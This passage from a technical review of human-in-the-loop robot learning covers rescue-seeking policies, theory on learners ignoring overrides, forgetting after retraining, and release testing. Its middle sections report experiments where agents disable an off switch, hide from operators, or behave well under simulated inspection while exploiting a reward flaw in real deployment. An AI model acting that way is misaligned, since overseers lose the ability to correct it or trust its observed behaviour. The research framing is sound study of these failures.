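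This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only one run of each changed version, with one person. A policy that had never learned to stay on the road would also leave it in the test. Stronger evidence would be takeovers becoming more frequent during training in places where the policy had already learned to drive safely.

HACO may also be especially prone to this problem. It gives no reward for the task, so value comes mainly from takeovers, and HACO can assign high value to the states around them. A method that rewards the robot for finishing the task provides another source of value.

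The full version of HACO still drove more cautiously than the policies from ordinary reinforcement learning. It drove slowly and often gave way at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the person supervising it, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

### Later driving work and VLAs

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) kept the takeover cost. It too learns to drive without a task reward and trains a value function to keep future takeover costs low. It adds a second cost for disturbing the traffic behind the car, because a policy can avoid a collision by braking suddenly and still disrupt the drivers following it.

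As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a VLA learns to seek rescue. One could, since RECAP, for example, trains its value function on episodes that operators helped to complete. Q-OIL prevents its bonus for human-controlled steps from reaching the steps before a takeover. This removes one possible incentive to seek rescue, but it doesn't show that a VLA would otherwise have learned to exploit the bonus.

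*FailPoint-X* (2026) comes closer with a benchmark that trains VLAs on human takeovers and then tests them without human help. Operators take over from states in which a fixed policy has failed, and the trained policy then has to complete the task from other failure states. Cloning the takeovers gave a recovery rate 29.4 percentage points higher than further training on demonstrations did. An offline reinforcement learning method added another 1.5 points, too little to establish a further gain.

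These results show that a VLA can learn from rescues to recover on its own, but not whether it also gets into trouble more often. The benchmark also includes the normal task, where a policy that had learned to seek rescue should do worse. But the takeovers all come from one fixed policy, so the benchmark can't reproduce a loop in which each new policy is rescued more often than the last.

### Which learners ignore an override

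Whether a learner learns to rely on being rescued depends on how it estimates future reward. The theory began with Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruptibility, the property that interruptions do not change what an agent learns to do. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with another one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) summarizes their finding that Q-learning, a common algorithm, ignores such interruptions, while another algorithm, Sarsa, adapts to them unless modified.

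Langlois and Everitt generalized this to a modified-action decision process. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action and the environment responds to it. Their model adds a function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without an operator, this is just the policy's own probability of choosing a. During a takeover, it is the operator's. The function can also describe a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act.

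They compared four learning rules. The first three estimate the value of an action from the reward r and the discounted value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the best action available in the next state.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would choose.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually executes, including any override.
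- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favor those that collect the most reward.

In the driving example, suppose every action the policy can take at the edge leads to a crash. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa assign a value of 0 to heading for the edge, because Q-learning uses the best action the policy could take there and virtual Sarsa uses the action it would take. Empirical Sarsa assigns 0.98, because it uses the operator's action. Evolution strategies also favor heading for the edge, since those drives succeed most often. If the policy could steer back as well as the operator does, Q-learning would also assign 0.98, but the policy would then learn to make the recovery itself.

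Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if no overrides existed. The equations for their values do not include P_A, so they have the same solution with or without an operator. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently using. Whether an algorithm is on-policy or, like Q-learning, off-policy therefore does not predict whether it ignores overrides, contrary to what earlier researchers had suspected.

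The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A reliable operator prevents this, so the guarantee is weakest in the states where the operator is most dependable. If the operator takes over every time the car nears the edge, the learner never observes what the policy's own action would have done there. A neural network must then extrapolate the value of that action, perhaps from the operator's successful actions in the same place.

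The theory gives a rough way to sort the robot methods, although the proofs cover only small problems with a separate stored value for each state and action. HIL-SERL's target uses the action the current policy would take next, like virtual Sarsa. RECAP fits its value function to what happened in the recorded episodes, so it is closer to empirical Sarsa.

### How a penalty can teach a policy to avoid supervision

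The obvious remedy for rescue-seeking is to penalize takeovers, but a policy can reduce its takeovers either by driving better or by making it harder for the operator to step in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car has a third plan, taking a side lane where parked trucks block the operator's view, and that careful driving now triggers a takeover on 10% of drives.

| Plan | Joint success | Takeovers per drive | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 0.3 | Score, c = 0.6 |
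|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 80% | 0.1 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.74 |
| Head for the edge | 98% | 1 | **0.98** | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Use the hidden lane | 75% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** |

Careful driving is the best strategy only if the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.5. With a smaller penalty the policy seeks rescue, and with a larger one it hides. In a real system nobody knows these limits in advance, and they change as the policy improves.

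A penalty also removes the protection that Q-learning offers. The learner ignores overrides only if they don't affect the reward, and a penalty makes the reward depend on them.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated avoidance in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but the environment then replaces many of its actions with random ones.

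| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the four learners behaves as a designer would want in both environments, because each one either ignores the supervisor and damage to its own ability to act, or anticipates both.

In a third experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or for real. In either place, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. The real task was worth two points more than the simulated one. A supervisor checked what the policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a three-point penalty. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in the real task, and the supervisor stopped them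 every time. Empirical Sarsa switched to the simulated task, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The agents that ignored the supervisor scored lower, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are preferable because their misbehavior stays visible.

A robot arm is unlikely to plan a deception like this, but simpler forms of avoidance can look similar. In HACO, a car learned to avoid takeovers by not moving, and a policy trained with RLIF could do the same.

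Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, also warn that a takeover penalty can make a policy too cautious. When operators take over depends on their habits and attention as well as on real danger. If the penalty is part of the reward, it spreads to earlier steps, and the robot may start to avoid harmless positions that no operator objected to. Their method, WHIRL, therefore trains a network to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step. The policy is trained to keep this probability low, but the value function never includes it. The paper does not compare this with adding the prediction to the reward, so the advantage of keeping it separate is untested.

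### Are the states before a rescue overrated?

A value function trained on rescued episodes could assign high value to states where the robot is in trouble. If a robot jams a plug and the operator frees it, the episode may end in success, which then counts in favor of the steps that caused the jam. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods that train on recorded returns, and the HIL-SERL paper warns of a similar problem when operators repeatedly give long interventions.

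Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the error in value estimates on a real arm. They examined successful episodes, focusing on stretches before takeovers in which the robot seemed to be losing progress. They subtracted the return that followed in the recording from the estimated value, so a positive number means the estimate was too high.

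| Task | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Inserting a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Picking up a toy banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Moving a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

HIL-SERL's value estimates were too high on all five tasks. The true overestimates are probably larger than the measured ones, because the recorded returns include the rescues and the policy alone would probably have done worse. For the same reason, PACT's underestimates may be closer to what the policy could achieve alone. The comparison doesn't show that rescues caused the error, since value functions can be too high for other reasons and the study has no matching episodes without rescues. The policies were also much smaller than a VLA.

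PACT, Liu and colleagues' method, lowers the values directly. A model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed and finds where progress dropped before a takeover. At the takeover, the system compares the estimated values of the policy's action and the human's. If the policy's action has the higher value, the estimate conflicts with the operator's judgment, and training subtracts the difference from the targets for the bad stretch before the takeover. The last step gets the full correction, and the first gets about 5% of it. For example, if the policy's action has an estimated value of 0.7 and the human's 0.5, the last target falls by 0.2 and the first by about 0.01.

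Average success over the five tasks was 82.5% with PACT and 58.0% with HIL-SERL. PACT also trains the policy to prefer the human's actions, which accounts for some of the gain. On the block task after 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the value correction and 80% without the preference training. Correcting the values therefore seems to help the policy, whatever made them too high.

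Other evidence suggests that crediting the joint outcome is often harmless. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) train a value function on the recorded returns, without labels for who was in control. Their policy then copies either its own proposed action or a recorded one, whichever has the higher estimated value. In two simulated assembly tasks, the best version succeeded without human help in 99% of attempts after less than half an hour of training. HIL-SERL reached 100% on both tasks but took more than three hours.

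The result is compatible with the driving example. A peg that jams and needs rescue takes longer to insert, so discounting lowers the value of that success. Once the policy can insert the peg directly, rescue has no advantage. A policy is more likely to depend on rescue when the operator can do something the policy cannot learn to do nearly as well. Wang and Wang report the best checkpoint of each run and do not say whether the policy sought takeovers earlier in training.

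Human data can even lower the estimated values of bad states. In *ROVE*, a value function trained without human experience was too optimistic about a whiteboard the robot had only partly erased, and adding human experience lowered its estimates. This comparison covers only one recorded attempt. ROVE also penalizes needing a takeover, which lowers the values of states that lead to a rescue. The result fits the view that the problem lies in how a method credits rescued episodes, rather than in using them.

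Rescued episodes therefore plausibly inflate the estimated values of states before a takeover, but this is still an inference. To test it directly, researchers could restore a simulator to states just before a takeover, let the policy continue alone many times, and compare its success rate with the estimated value. *FailPoint-X* already provides restorable failure states, so the experiment looks feasible for a VLA.

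### Checks for a policy that has to work alone

The most useful check is to evaluate the policy without an operator. WHIRL disabled the takeover pedal in its final tests, so the operator could only press an emergency stop. Timeouts, dropped objects and movements outside the workspace counted as failures. The robot succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on five tasks, including all 30 attempts at picking up a cube. Even 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, so a policy that will run all day needs a longer test.

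When a robot is too dangerous to test this way, records from supervised operation can still give a range for the policy's success rate without help. Suppose that in 100 episodes, the policy completes 80 without help, 18 succeed after the operator takes over, and 2 fail without a takeover. The joint success rate is 98%, but the policy alone would have succeeded in between 80 and 98 of these episodes, depending on how many of the 18 takeovers were necessary.

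An intervention rate should be reported with the number of failures, because the rate can fall without the policy improving, for example if the robot has stopped attempting anything difficult. A fall like the one ARMADA reports for its robots is encouraging only if failures do not rise. Gao and colleagues note in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may lower costs, but that withholding help a robot needs can make it less safe or stop it from finishing.

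In WHIRL's experiments, the intervention rate alone made a baseline policy look more reliable than it was in tests without an operator. On the three picking tasks, this baseline, which lacked WHIRL's predictive model, eventually needed no interventions during training. In the tests, it succeeded in 83%, 77% and 60% of attempts. Part of the gap may exist because the operator intervened only when the robot was about to leave the workspace or had dropped or was losing the object, while the tests also counted timeouts as failures. The tested version may also have come from slightly earlier in training.

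The intervention rate also depends on how interventions are counted. Yin and colleagues divide the steps under human control in the last five episodes by all the steps in those episodes. If two episodes last 400 steps each, and the operator takes over for 4 steps in one and 200 in the other, the intervention rate is 100% by episode and 25.5% by step. The step rate better reflects how much work the operator did, but a 4-step rescue can still decide whether the task succeeds. *ReF-HIL* plots the autonomous success rate, intervention rate and episode length over training, which makes it easier to notice a policy that needs less help only because it is doing less.

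During training, a team can also cut the return at the takeover, so that the operator's later success does not count toward the policy's earlier steps. In the driving example, heading for the edge then scores 0, while careful driving still scores 0.80. The operator's steps can stay in the data as examples of how to recover.

If a robot loses one point per step until it succeeds, ending the return at a takeover with a value of 0 would reward the robot for being taken over. A robot that expects to need another 200 steps could avoid losing 200 points by provoking a takeover. The takeover therefore has to carry a penalty about as large as that for a failure, as ROVE's 500-point penalty is. *ReF-HIL* also has the operator mark states from which recovery is impossible, and training gives them the value of continuing to lose points without ever succeeding.

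If the operator often steps in early, treating every takeover as a failure penalizes the policy too heavily, because it might have recovered alone. Occasionally letting the robot continue, where a failure would do no damage, shows how often it can recover. It also provides data on what happens without a rescue, which is missing when a reliable operator always steps in.

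## Forgetting and regressions after retraining on corrections

A policy that works well without human help can lose skills at the next update. Operators correct what went wrong, so a week of corrections might show forty ways to free a jammed memory stick and almost no pickups. Retraining changes weights that the policy also uses for pickups, and if the new data contain only jams, the training loss falls even if the policy can no longer do pickups. Engineers call a drop in performance on something the previous version did well a regression, and researchers call the wholesale loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

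### Training on recoveries alone

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) measured how much a VLA forgets when it trains only on recoveries. They tested π0-FAST, which outputs actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, on ten simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The initial policy, trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, succeeded in 87.6% of attempts on five of the tasks but only 32.0% on the other five.

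The new data covered only the five weak tasks. A separate model used the policy's token probabilities to estimate when the robot needed help. Karli and Fitzgerald reset the simulator to the first such moment in each rollout and recorded an expert completing the task from there, much like a robot-gated takeover that lasts until the end of the episode. They then fine-tuned copies of the first policy on different mixtures of data. Replay means mixing older data, here the original demonstrations, into training so that a policy keeps its earlier skills. Each figure in the table comes from 50 rollouts per task.

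| Training data | All ten tasks | Five weak tasks | Five strong tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, no new data | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries only, from every uncertain moment | 16.2% | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| Recoveries and replay | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Recoveries and replay, old scaling | 61.6% | 34.4% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary demonstrations of the weak tasks and replay | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |

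Training on recoveries alone more than halved overall success, and success fell most on the weak tasks, even though all the new data came from them. This is probably because every recovery starts partway through a task, and a policy that has forgotten how to begin never reaches the point where the recovery would help. Collecting recoveries from every uncertain moment made the drop worse. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, but performance on the strong tasks kept falling with further training.

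The gap between 28.4% without replay and 72.4% with it overstates the effect of replay, because the two runs also scaled the data differently. VLAs train on actions rescaled using statistics from the dataset. The runs without replay kept the old statistics, while the best replay run used new ones. With the old statistics, replay reached 61.6%, which narrows the gap from 44 points to 33. Replay still prevented the collapse, but with the old statistics the policy was hardly better than before the update.

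The recoveries were much more useful than the same number of ordinary demonstrations when mixed with old data, so they seem to be the most valuable data to add, though also the riskiest to train on alone.

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with human corrections on a real robot arm. The policies learned four tasks, including pouring and inserting a part into an angle grinder, from eight demonstrations each. For each task, the team chose four conditions in which the policy usually failed and recorded ten corrected rollouts for each. Fine-tuning the whole policy on these corrections alone raised success in the chosen conditions from 2.5% to 90%. But success across a grid of 30 ordinary starting positions fell from 49.8% to 36.7%. Three of the four chosen conditions lie inside that grid. If they are among the 30 positions, success on the other 27 fell from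 about 55% to 31%.

Ordinary demonstrations can do the same damage if they are narrow enough. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) took a policy that succeeded in 90.8% of attempts on ten tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, and fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations of stacking one block on another. The policy then stacked blocks 93% of the time, but its success rate on the ten earlier tasks fell to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. The fine-tuning data included no corrections, so its narrowness is probably enough to explain the loss.

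### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

By contrast, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found little forgetting when they used reinforcement learning to train a VLA on one simulated task after another, without access to data from earlier tasks. On three sets of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, from 56% to 93% and from 83% to 90%. Success on tasks the policy had already learned fell by 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points on the first two sets and rose by 2.4 on the third. With supervised training instead, it fell by 78.7 points on the first set.

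Their explanation is that the two methods differ in which actions they can make more likely. Supervised training raises the probability of whatever action is in the data, however unlikely the old policy was to choose it. On-policy reinforcement learning samples actions from the current policy and raises the probability of those that turn out better than usual. Suppose a policy backs away from a jammed stick once in 1,000 attempts. Supervised training can start changing the weights after a single recorded retreat, while reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts on average to sample one. Until then, it can only shift probability among actions the policy already takes.

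A standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

log(π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o))

over the actions that the new policy chooses. An action whose probability rises from 0.1% to 50% contributes about 3.1 to this average, and one that rises from 30% to 50% contributes about 0.26. Research on language models has found that forgetting increases with this distance, and Hu and colleagues argue that the same holds for VLAs.

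Staying close to the old policy was not enough by itself. In these experiments, training changed only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

When training changed all the weights instead, the policy lost 40.9 points on earlier tasks, even with reinforcement learning. A small network with 12 million parameters ended with only 13.1% success. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model with billions of parameters can change in so many directions that an update for one task rarely disturbs another. By their measure, an update for a new task interfered with earlier knowledge about eight times as much in the small network as in the VLA.

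This result offers limited reassurance to a team that retrains on takeovers. Operators step in to do what the policy was not going to do, so training on their actions pulls the policy away from its old behavior. HIL-SERL and RECAP both train on operator steps, and this study does not show that policies trained with those methods would forget as little. The recipe also took about 50,000 practice rollouts, which are easy to run in a simulator but would take a real robot months. VLAs that generate actions by denoising needed tighter limits on the adapter.

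### Replay and its substitutes

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep the old data and train on it again. In *RECALL*, replaying only the demonstrations of the ten test tasks gave 68.6% success, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 72.4% with the full dataset. Replaying only the demonstrations of the five weak tasks gave 63.2%, and success on the strong tasks fell to 83.6%, compared with 90.0% when replay covered all ten. Replay protects the skills whose demonstrations it includes, so a team has to know which skills it wants to keep.

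The old data take up storage and lengthen training. They can also outweigh the new data, as in the CR-DAgger experiments. Fixing the share of each class of data in training, as Sirius does, prevents this.

Many teams do not have the old data, because the developer of a pretrained VLA may release the weights but not the dataset. Garg and colleagues therefore generate replay data by running the old policy on tasks it has already learned, and mix these recordings equally with the new demonstrations. In simulation, success on the earlier tasks was 70.6% with ten such rollouts per task, compared with 85.6% when replaying the stored demonstrations. Success on the new stacking task was 98% and 97%, respectively.

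This worked even with recordings of failed attempts. On Garg and colleagues' real robot, the original π0.5 reached for the right object but never managed to grasp it. After training on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, the policy could grasp, but it no longer carried objects to a container when asked. Adding the original policy's failed pick-and-place attempts to the training data raised success on that task from 0% to 55%, because those attempts preserved the motion that follows the grasp.

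This remedy needs care, because training on the policy's own steps ruined performance on the strawberry task in *I3L*. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, recording more rollouts improved retention on tasks the old policy did well but worsened retention on tasks the policy did badly. On the real robot, training with poorly filtered rollouts produced a worse policy than training without rollouts. The policy's own steps are probably safest as replay for skills it already has, and riskiest around the mistakes that operators are trying to correct.

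*FlowCorrect* supports this with much less data. When Welte and colleagues added five successful uncorrected rollouts per task to the corrections, fine-tuning the whole policy gave 57.5% success on the ordinary positions instead of 36.7%. Success in the difficult conditions stayed above 90%.

A team can also try to limit how much the weights change. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training loss,

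λ · Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_0,j)²,

where θ_0,j is the old value of weight j, F_j estimates how important that weight was for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *RECALL*, this kept success on the strong tasks at 90.8%, but the weak tasks stayed at 32.0%, exactly where they had started. A very low learning rate gave 91.2% and 34.4%. Both methods mostly prevented forgetting by preventing learning.

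LoRA is a poor substitute for replay in supervised training. In Hu and colleagues' supervised run, the model still forgot nearly everything with LoRA. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, LoRA without replay left success on the earlier tasks at 28.0%, compared with 16.6% when training changed all the weights. Adding LoRA to replay left retention about the same and lowered success on stacking from 97% to 77%.

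### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

RECAP begins every round from its pretrained checkpoint, and the Pixel-UMI team retrains from scratch, so damage from one round does not carry over to the next through the weights. But restarting does not prevent forgetting within a round. Every run in *RECALL* started from the same first policy, and training on recoveries alone still collapsed.

A restarted policy has to relearn everything since the checkpoint, so each round takes more training than the last. If every round adds the same amount of data and training time is proportional to the total, ten rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training. Training only on the newest data would take 10, but a team that continues from the latest version also needs to replay some older data, which narrows the difference.

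### Freezing the base policy

A third approach leaves the old weights alone and trains a small addition. Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, use the random noise from which a denoising policy generates its actions. For a given observation, the noise completely determines the action. In π0.5, ten small steps turn one into the other:

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt · v(x_k, t_k, o),

where x_0 is the noise, x_10 is the action, and v is the frozen network. When an operator corrects the robot, FlowDAgger runs these steps backward to find the noise that would have made the frozen policy produce the operator's action. A small network then learns to choose that noise when it sees a similar observation.

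Each backward step has to find x_k from x_{k+1}, but v depends on x_k. The method starts by guessing that x_k equals x_{k+1} and improves the guess five times. Suppose a forward step subtracts 20% of x, so that 1.00 becomes 0.80. Going back from 0.80, the first improvement gives 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.96, the second gives 0.992, and the third gives 0.998. On a simulated assembly task, five improvements per step led to a policy that succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 59% for a single backward pass per step and 64% for the frozen policy.

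To test retention, Murray and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a simulated hammering task with 50 rollouts or demonstrations, then tested it on five other tasks that it had almost mastered before the adaptation. The table also shows results for pushing, one of those five tasks.

| Method | Hammering | Average of five other tasks | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% | 56% |
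| Residual policy trained on corrections | 56% | 69% | 8% |
| LoRA trained on corrections | 68% | 30% | 36% |
| Whole policy fine-tuned on demonstrations | 80% | 2% | 0% |

On average, FlowDAgger retained far more of its earlier performance than fine-tuning did, but it fell 40 points on pushing. The residual policy did even worse on that task. Both methods leave the original weights unchanged, but the robot's behavior can still change because the added network also runs in situations it never trained on. To reduce this problem, FlowDAgger uses a form of replay in which half of each training batch comes from successful rollouts without corrections. This encourages the network to keep selecting the noise that worked before.

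*FlowCorrect* keeps the original policy frozen and trains a small LoRA adapter to steer its actions toward corrections, which operators give by nudging the robot with a virtual reality controller. A second network predicts from the observation whether a person would correct the robot, and the adapter takes effect only when that prediction exceeds 0.5. The table compares this with fine-tuning the whole policy on the same data.

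| Version | 30 ordinary positions | Difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 49.8% | 2.5% |
| FlowCorrect | 65.0% | 83.8% |
| FlowCorrect without the switch | 54.2% | 70.6% |
| FlowCorrect without uncorrected rollouts | 55.8% | 81.9% |
| Whole policy fine-tuned | 57.5% | 91.9% |

FlowCorrect did best on the ordinary positions, and training it took 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 53 minutes and 19 gigabytes for fine-tuning the whole policy. Fine-tuning the whole policy did better on the difficult conditions. Much of that difference came from pouring into a smaller cup, where FlowCorrect succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and the fine-tuned policy in all 10. FlowCorrect also struggled when two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions, because the adapter learned one correction and applied it to both.

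A frozen base also limits what corrections can teach. FlowDAgger can only produce actions that the original policy could have generated from some noise input, so a robot that has never learned to turn a screw will need its main weights retrained. Five to twenty corrected episodes improved the policy on all eight real tasks tested, and the success rate for packing a toolbox rose from 13% to 80%. The tests did not measure whether the policy retained its earlier skills.

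The main practical advantage may be that a team can undo the change, since switching off the added network restores the robot's previous behavior exactly. If the current task is known, the team can use the addition for hammering and leave it off for pushing. This gets harder to manage as additions accumulate, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show how many a policy can support.

### How many trials a release test needs

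None of these remedies guarantees that a new version is as good as the old one, so somebody has to test it. A collapse like the one on Garg and colleagues' earlier tasks shows up within a few attempts. Small regressions are much harder to find. Suppose the old version succeeds 95% of the time and the new one 90%. The robot now fails twice as often, which customers would certainly notice. To detect the drop with a probability of 80%, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, each version needs about

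n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430 trials.

At five minutes per trial, that is 36 hours of robot time for each version.

With 20 trials each, the worse version would do at least as well as the better one about 39% of the time. Twenty trials per version can reliably detect a fall from 95% only if the new rate is roughly 60% or lower. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 46 trials per version, and a fall to 85% takes about 140. Differences of the same size take more trials to detect when success rates are closer to 50%. In *RECALL*, success rates of 72.4% and 68.4% were not significantly different even with 500 rollouts each, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 2,000 each.

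Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points, the rate falls from 95% to 85%. Detecting the first of those losses would take about 2,200 trials per version, but detecting the total would take only 140. This is a reason to compare a new version with an older reference version as well as with the one it replaces.

Sequential tests can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their stopping limits account for the extra chance of a false alarm each time a team checks the results. Ordinary tests don't account for this. If a team repeats one at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points and stops when it shows a drop, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

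Suppose long records put the old version's success rate at 95%, and the team wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 90%. A method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s keeps a running score:

- Each failure adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 0.69, because failure is twice as likely at a success rate of 90%.
- Each success subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.054.
- The team rejects the new version if the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.77.
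- It accepts the new version if the score falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) ≈ −1.56.

The test rejects if the first four trials all fail and accepts if the first 29 all succeed. On average, it takes about 80 trials if the success rate is still 95% and about 90 if it has fallen to 90%. A fixed test with the same error rates takes about 150. These numbers are well below 430 because both tests treat the old version's rate as known and check only for a drop.

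Often nobody knows the old rate that precisely, so both versions need new trials. For this case, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot policies using a stopping rule designed to be close to optimal.

### Regression suites, staged rollout and rollback

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every new version has to pass. For a robot, it might specify the objects, their starting positions and the instruction for each trial, like the grid of 30 positions in *FlowCorrect*. Fixed conditions make it less likely that one version gets easier trials than another. The suite should cover failures that earlier updates fixed, as well as skills that nobody has corrected recently, since a correction dataset leaves those out.

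The results need checking task by task. If one task in ten falls from 95% to 45% and the others stay the same, the average drops by only 5 points. But testing ten tasks separately at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Running extra trials on any task that looks worse is a reasonable compromise. A test suite also loses its value if its scenes end up in the training data or if the team keeps adjusting the policy until it passes.

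No test suite covers every kitchen or every shirt, so a cautious team releases the new version to a few robots first. If a company has 50 robots that each attempt a task 40 times a day, five robots with the new version would make 430 attempts in a little over two days. The other 45 keep the old version and show whether something else has changed, such as a new supplier of boxes. Choosing the five at random helps to keep one group from having mostly easy sites and the other mostly difficult ones. Attempts on the same robot are not independent, though. If one robot has a badly aligned camera, its 86 attempts provide much less information than 86 attempts spread over many robots.

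If operators can still step in, the comparison should count only attempts completed without an intervention as successes. The team should also decide before the release what result would make it go back to the old version, because otherwise it is easy to explain away the first bad results.

Restoring an earlier policy requires its scaling statistics and control software as well as its weights, so the team has to store all three together as one version. *RECALL* got 61.6% or 72.4% with the same recoveries and demonstrations, depending on which scaling statistics it used, and weights trained with one set of statistics may produce badly scaled actions when run with another. Corrections collected during a failed release can still be useful, although some of them will fix mistakes that the restored policy never makes.

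## Robot fleets that retrain on operator corrections

Releasing a new policy to five robots out of fifty is cautious but slow. Some research fleets now update much faster. A central computer keeps training the policy while the robots work, and each robot loads the latest version before its next attempt. A correction on one robot can help all the others within minutes, and the shared data include more objects and mistakes than a single robot would encounter. However, a bad update also spreads quickly, and each operator may have to look after several robots.

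### Too few operators

Suppose 16 robots each need help 5% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that two or more need it at the same moment is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ − 16 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.19.

This 19% applies only if every robot gets help immediately. With a single operator, some robots wait, and others fail in the meantime. In a standard queueing model, where the times between failures and the lengths of rescues vary randomly, two or more robots need help about 51% of the time, and 1.3 robots are waiting on average. A second operator reduces the average number waiting to about 0.1.

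A real fleet may do worse, because robots that share a policy also share its weaknesses. If a supplier changes the shape of a carton, every robot that handles it may need help at the same time.

When several robots need help at once, Fleet-DAgger (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assigns the available operators to the robots with the highest priority scores. One version puts robots that have already violated a constraint first, then ranks them by how uncertain the policy is and how likely it is to fail. The shared policy learns from the operators' actions.

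Hoque and colleagues measure a fleet's performance by return on human effort, essentially its total reward divided by the amount of human help. In a simulated fleet of 100 robots, their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But a higher ratio doesn't always mean a better fleet. If one fleet completes 60 tasks with 10 minutes of help and another completes 95 with 50 minutes, the first has the higher ratio, at 6 tasks per minute of help versus 1.9. A company that loses money on every failed task might still pay for the extra 40 minutes.

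### Calling for help automatically

Priorities are useful only if the system can detect which robots need help. Sirius-Fleet, a 2024 successor to Sirius for robots that do many different tasks, uses a visual world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop if the policy continues. It calls an operator when the predicted future resembles a failure or is unfamiliar. The criteria adapt as the policy improves, so calls become rarer. Part of the fall in the intervention rate may therefore come from looser criteria.

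Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a failure detector that compares each rollout with the demonstrations. It encodes the camera images from the rollout so far and looks for the cheapest way to match them to the images in a demonstration, where matching two moments costs more the less alike they are. The failure score is the cost for the closest demonstration:

λ = min over n of Σ μ_ij · c(i, j),

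where c(i, j) is the cost of matching moment i of demonstration n to moment j of the rollout, and μ_ij is the weight that the cheapest matching gives to that pair. The system calls for help when λ exceeds a threshold based on successful rollouts. The request goes into a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest one. This is simpler than Fleet-DAgger's priorities, but a robot that is about to break something has to wait its turn.

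Some failures, such as a spilled cup of marbles, can't be corrected by moving the robot's arm. The robot then rewinds its own movements to the last moment at which λ was no more than a fifth of its current value, while a person restores the scene. In RaC, the operator has to back the robot out instead. Someone still has to be in the room to restore the scene, so remote operators alone are not enough.

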